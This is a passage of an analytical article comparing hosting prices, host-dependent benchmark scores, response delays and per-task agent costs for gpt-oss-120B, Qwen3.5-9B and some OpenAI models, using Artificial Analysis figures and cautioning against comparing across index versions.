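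The same competition has pushed down the price of gpt-oss-120B. Its cheapest host charges a blended $0.04 per million tokens, against $0.11 for the cheapest host of the 9B. (The blend assumes seven repeated input tokens, which hosts often discount, and two new ones for each output token.)

However, a cheap or fast host may not deliver the published scores. Artificial Analysis runs a short set of tests on each host and compares the result with a reference version of the model. For gpt-oss-120B, hosts appear to range from 72% of the reference score at Google to 101% at Amazon, with Cerebras at 87%. Those gaps are larger than most differences between gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-9B.

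The listed waiting times may also understate how long the 9B takes. Artificial Analysis lists a wait of 41 seconds before the first word of the answer for the 9B, 11 seconds for gpt-oss-120B, and 48 seconds for GPT-5 Nano at high effort or 23.5 at medium. For the two open models, the figures at each host work out to almost exactly 2,000 reasoning tokens divided by the host's speed, so the firm seems to have assumed the same amount of reasoning for both. The index totals suggest that the 9B uses 3.3 times as many reasoning tokens as gpt-oss-120B, which would make its wait nearly two minutes at 58 tokens per second.

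### The listed cost per task

Artificial Analysis lists an average cost per index task of $0.21 for the 9B and $0.11 for gpt-oss-120B. The 9B's cost is from version 4.3.2 of the index, and gpt-oss-120B's is from version 4.3. The small changes between versions could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of two.

A change of index version can matter far more. On the current version, Artificial Analysis puts gpt-oss-120B at $0.35 per task and 6.4 minutes of writing time, up from 2.2 minutes on version 4.3. Comparing that $0.35 with the 9B's $0.21, which comes from a different version, would wrongly suggest that the 9B is cheaper.

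The 9B probably cost more on these tasks mainly because it took more steps or carried a longer history from one step to the next, rather than because it wrote long answers. In an agent task, the host charges for the whole history again at each step, sometimes at a discount. On version 4.3, gpt-oss-120B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per task, which cost 1.6 cents at $0.595 per million, while its input cost about 9 cents. For longer answers alone to explain the extra 10 cents, the 9B would have to write about 500,000 more tokens per task.

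Artificial Analysis lists no cost per task or token count for GPT-5 Nano on these versions, but it lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on the same version as the 9B. With reasoning off, Terra cost $0.14 per task and scored 21, while the 9B cost $0.21 and scored 11. At low reasoning effort, Terra also cost $0.14 and scored 27.
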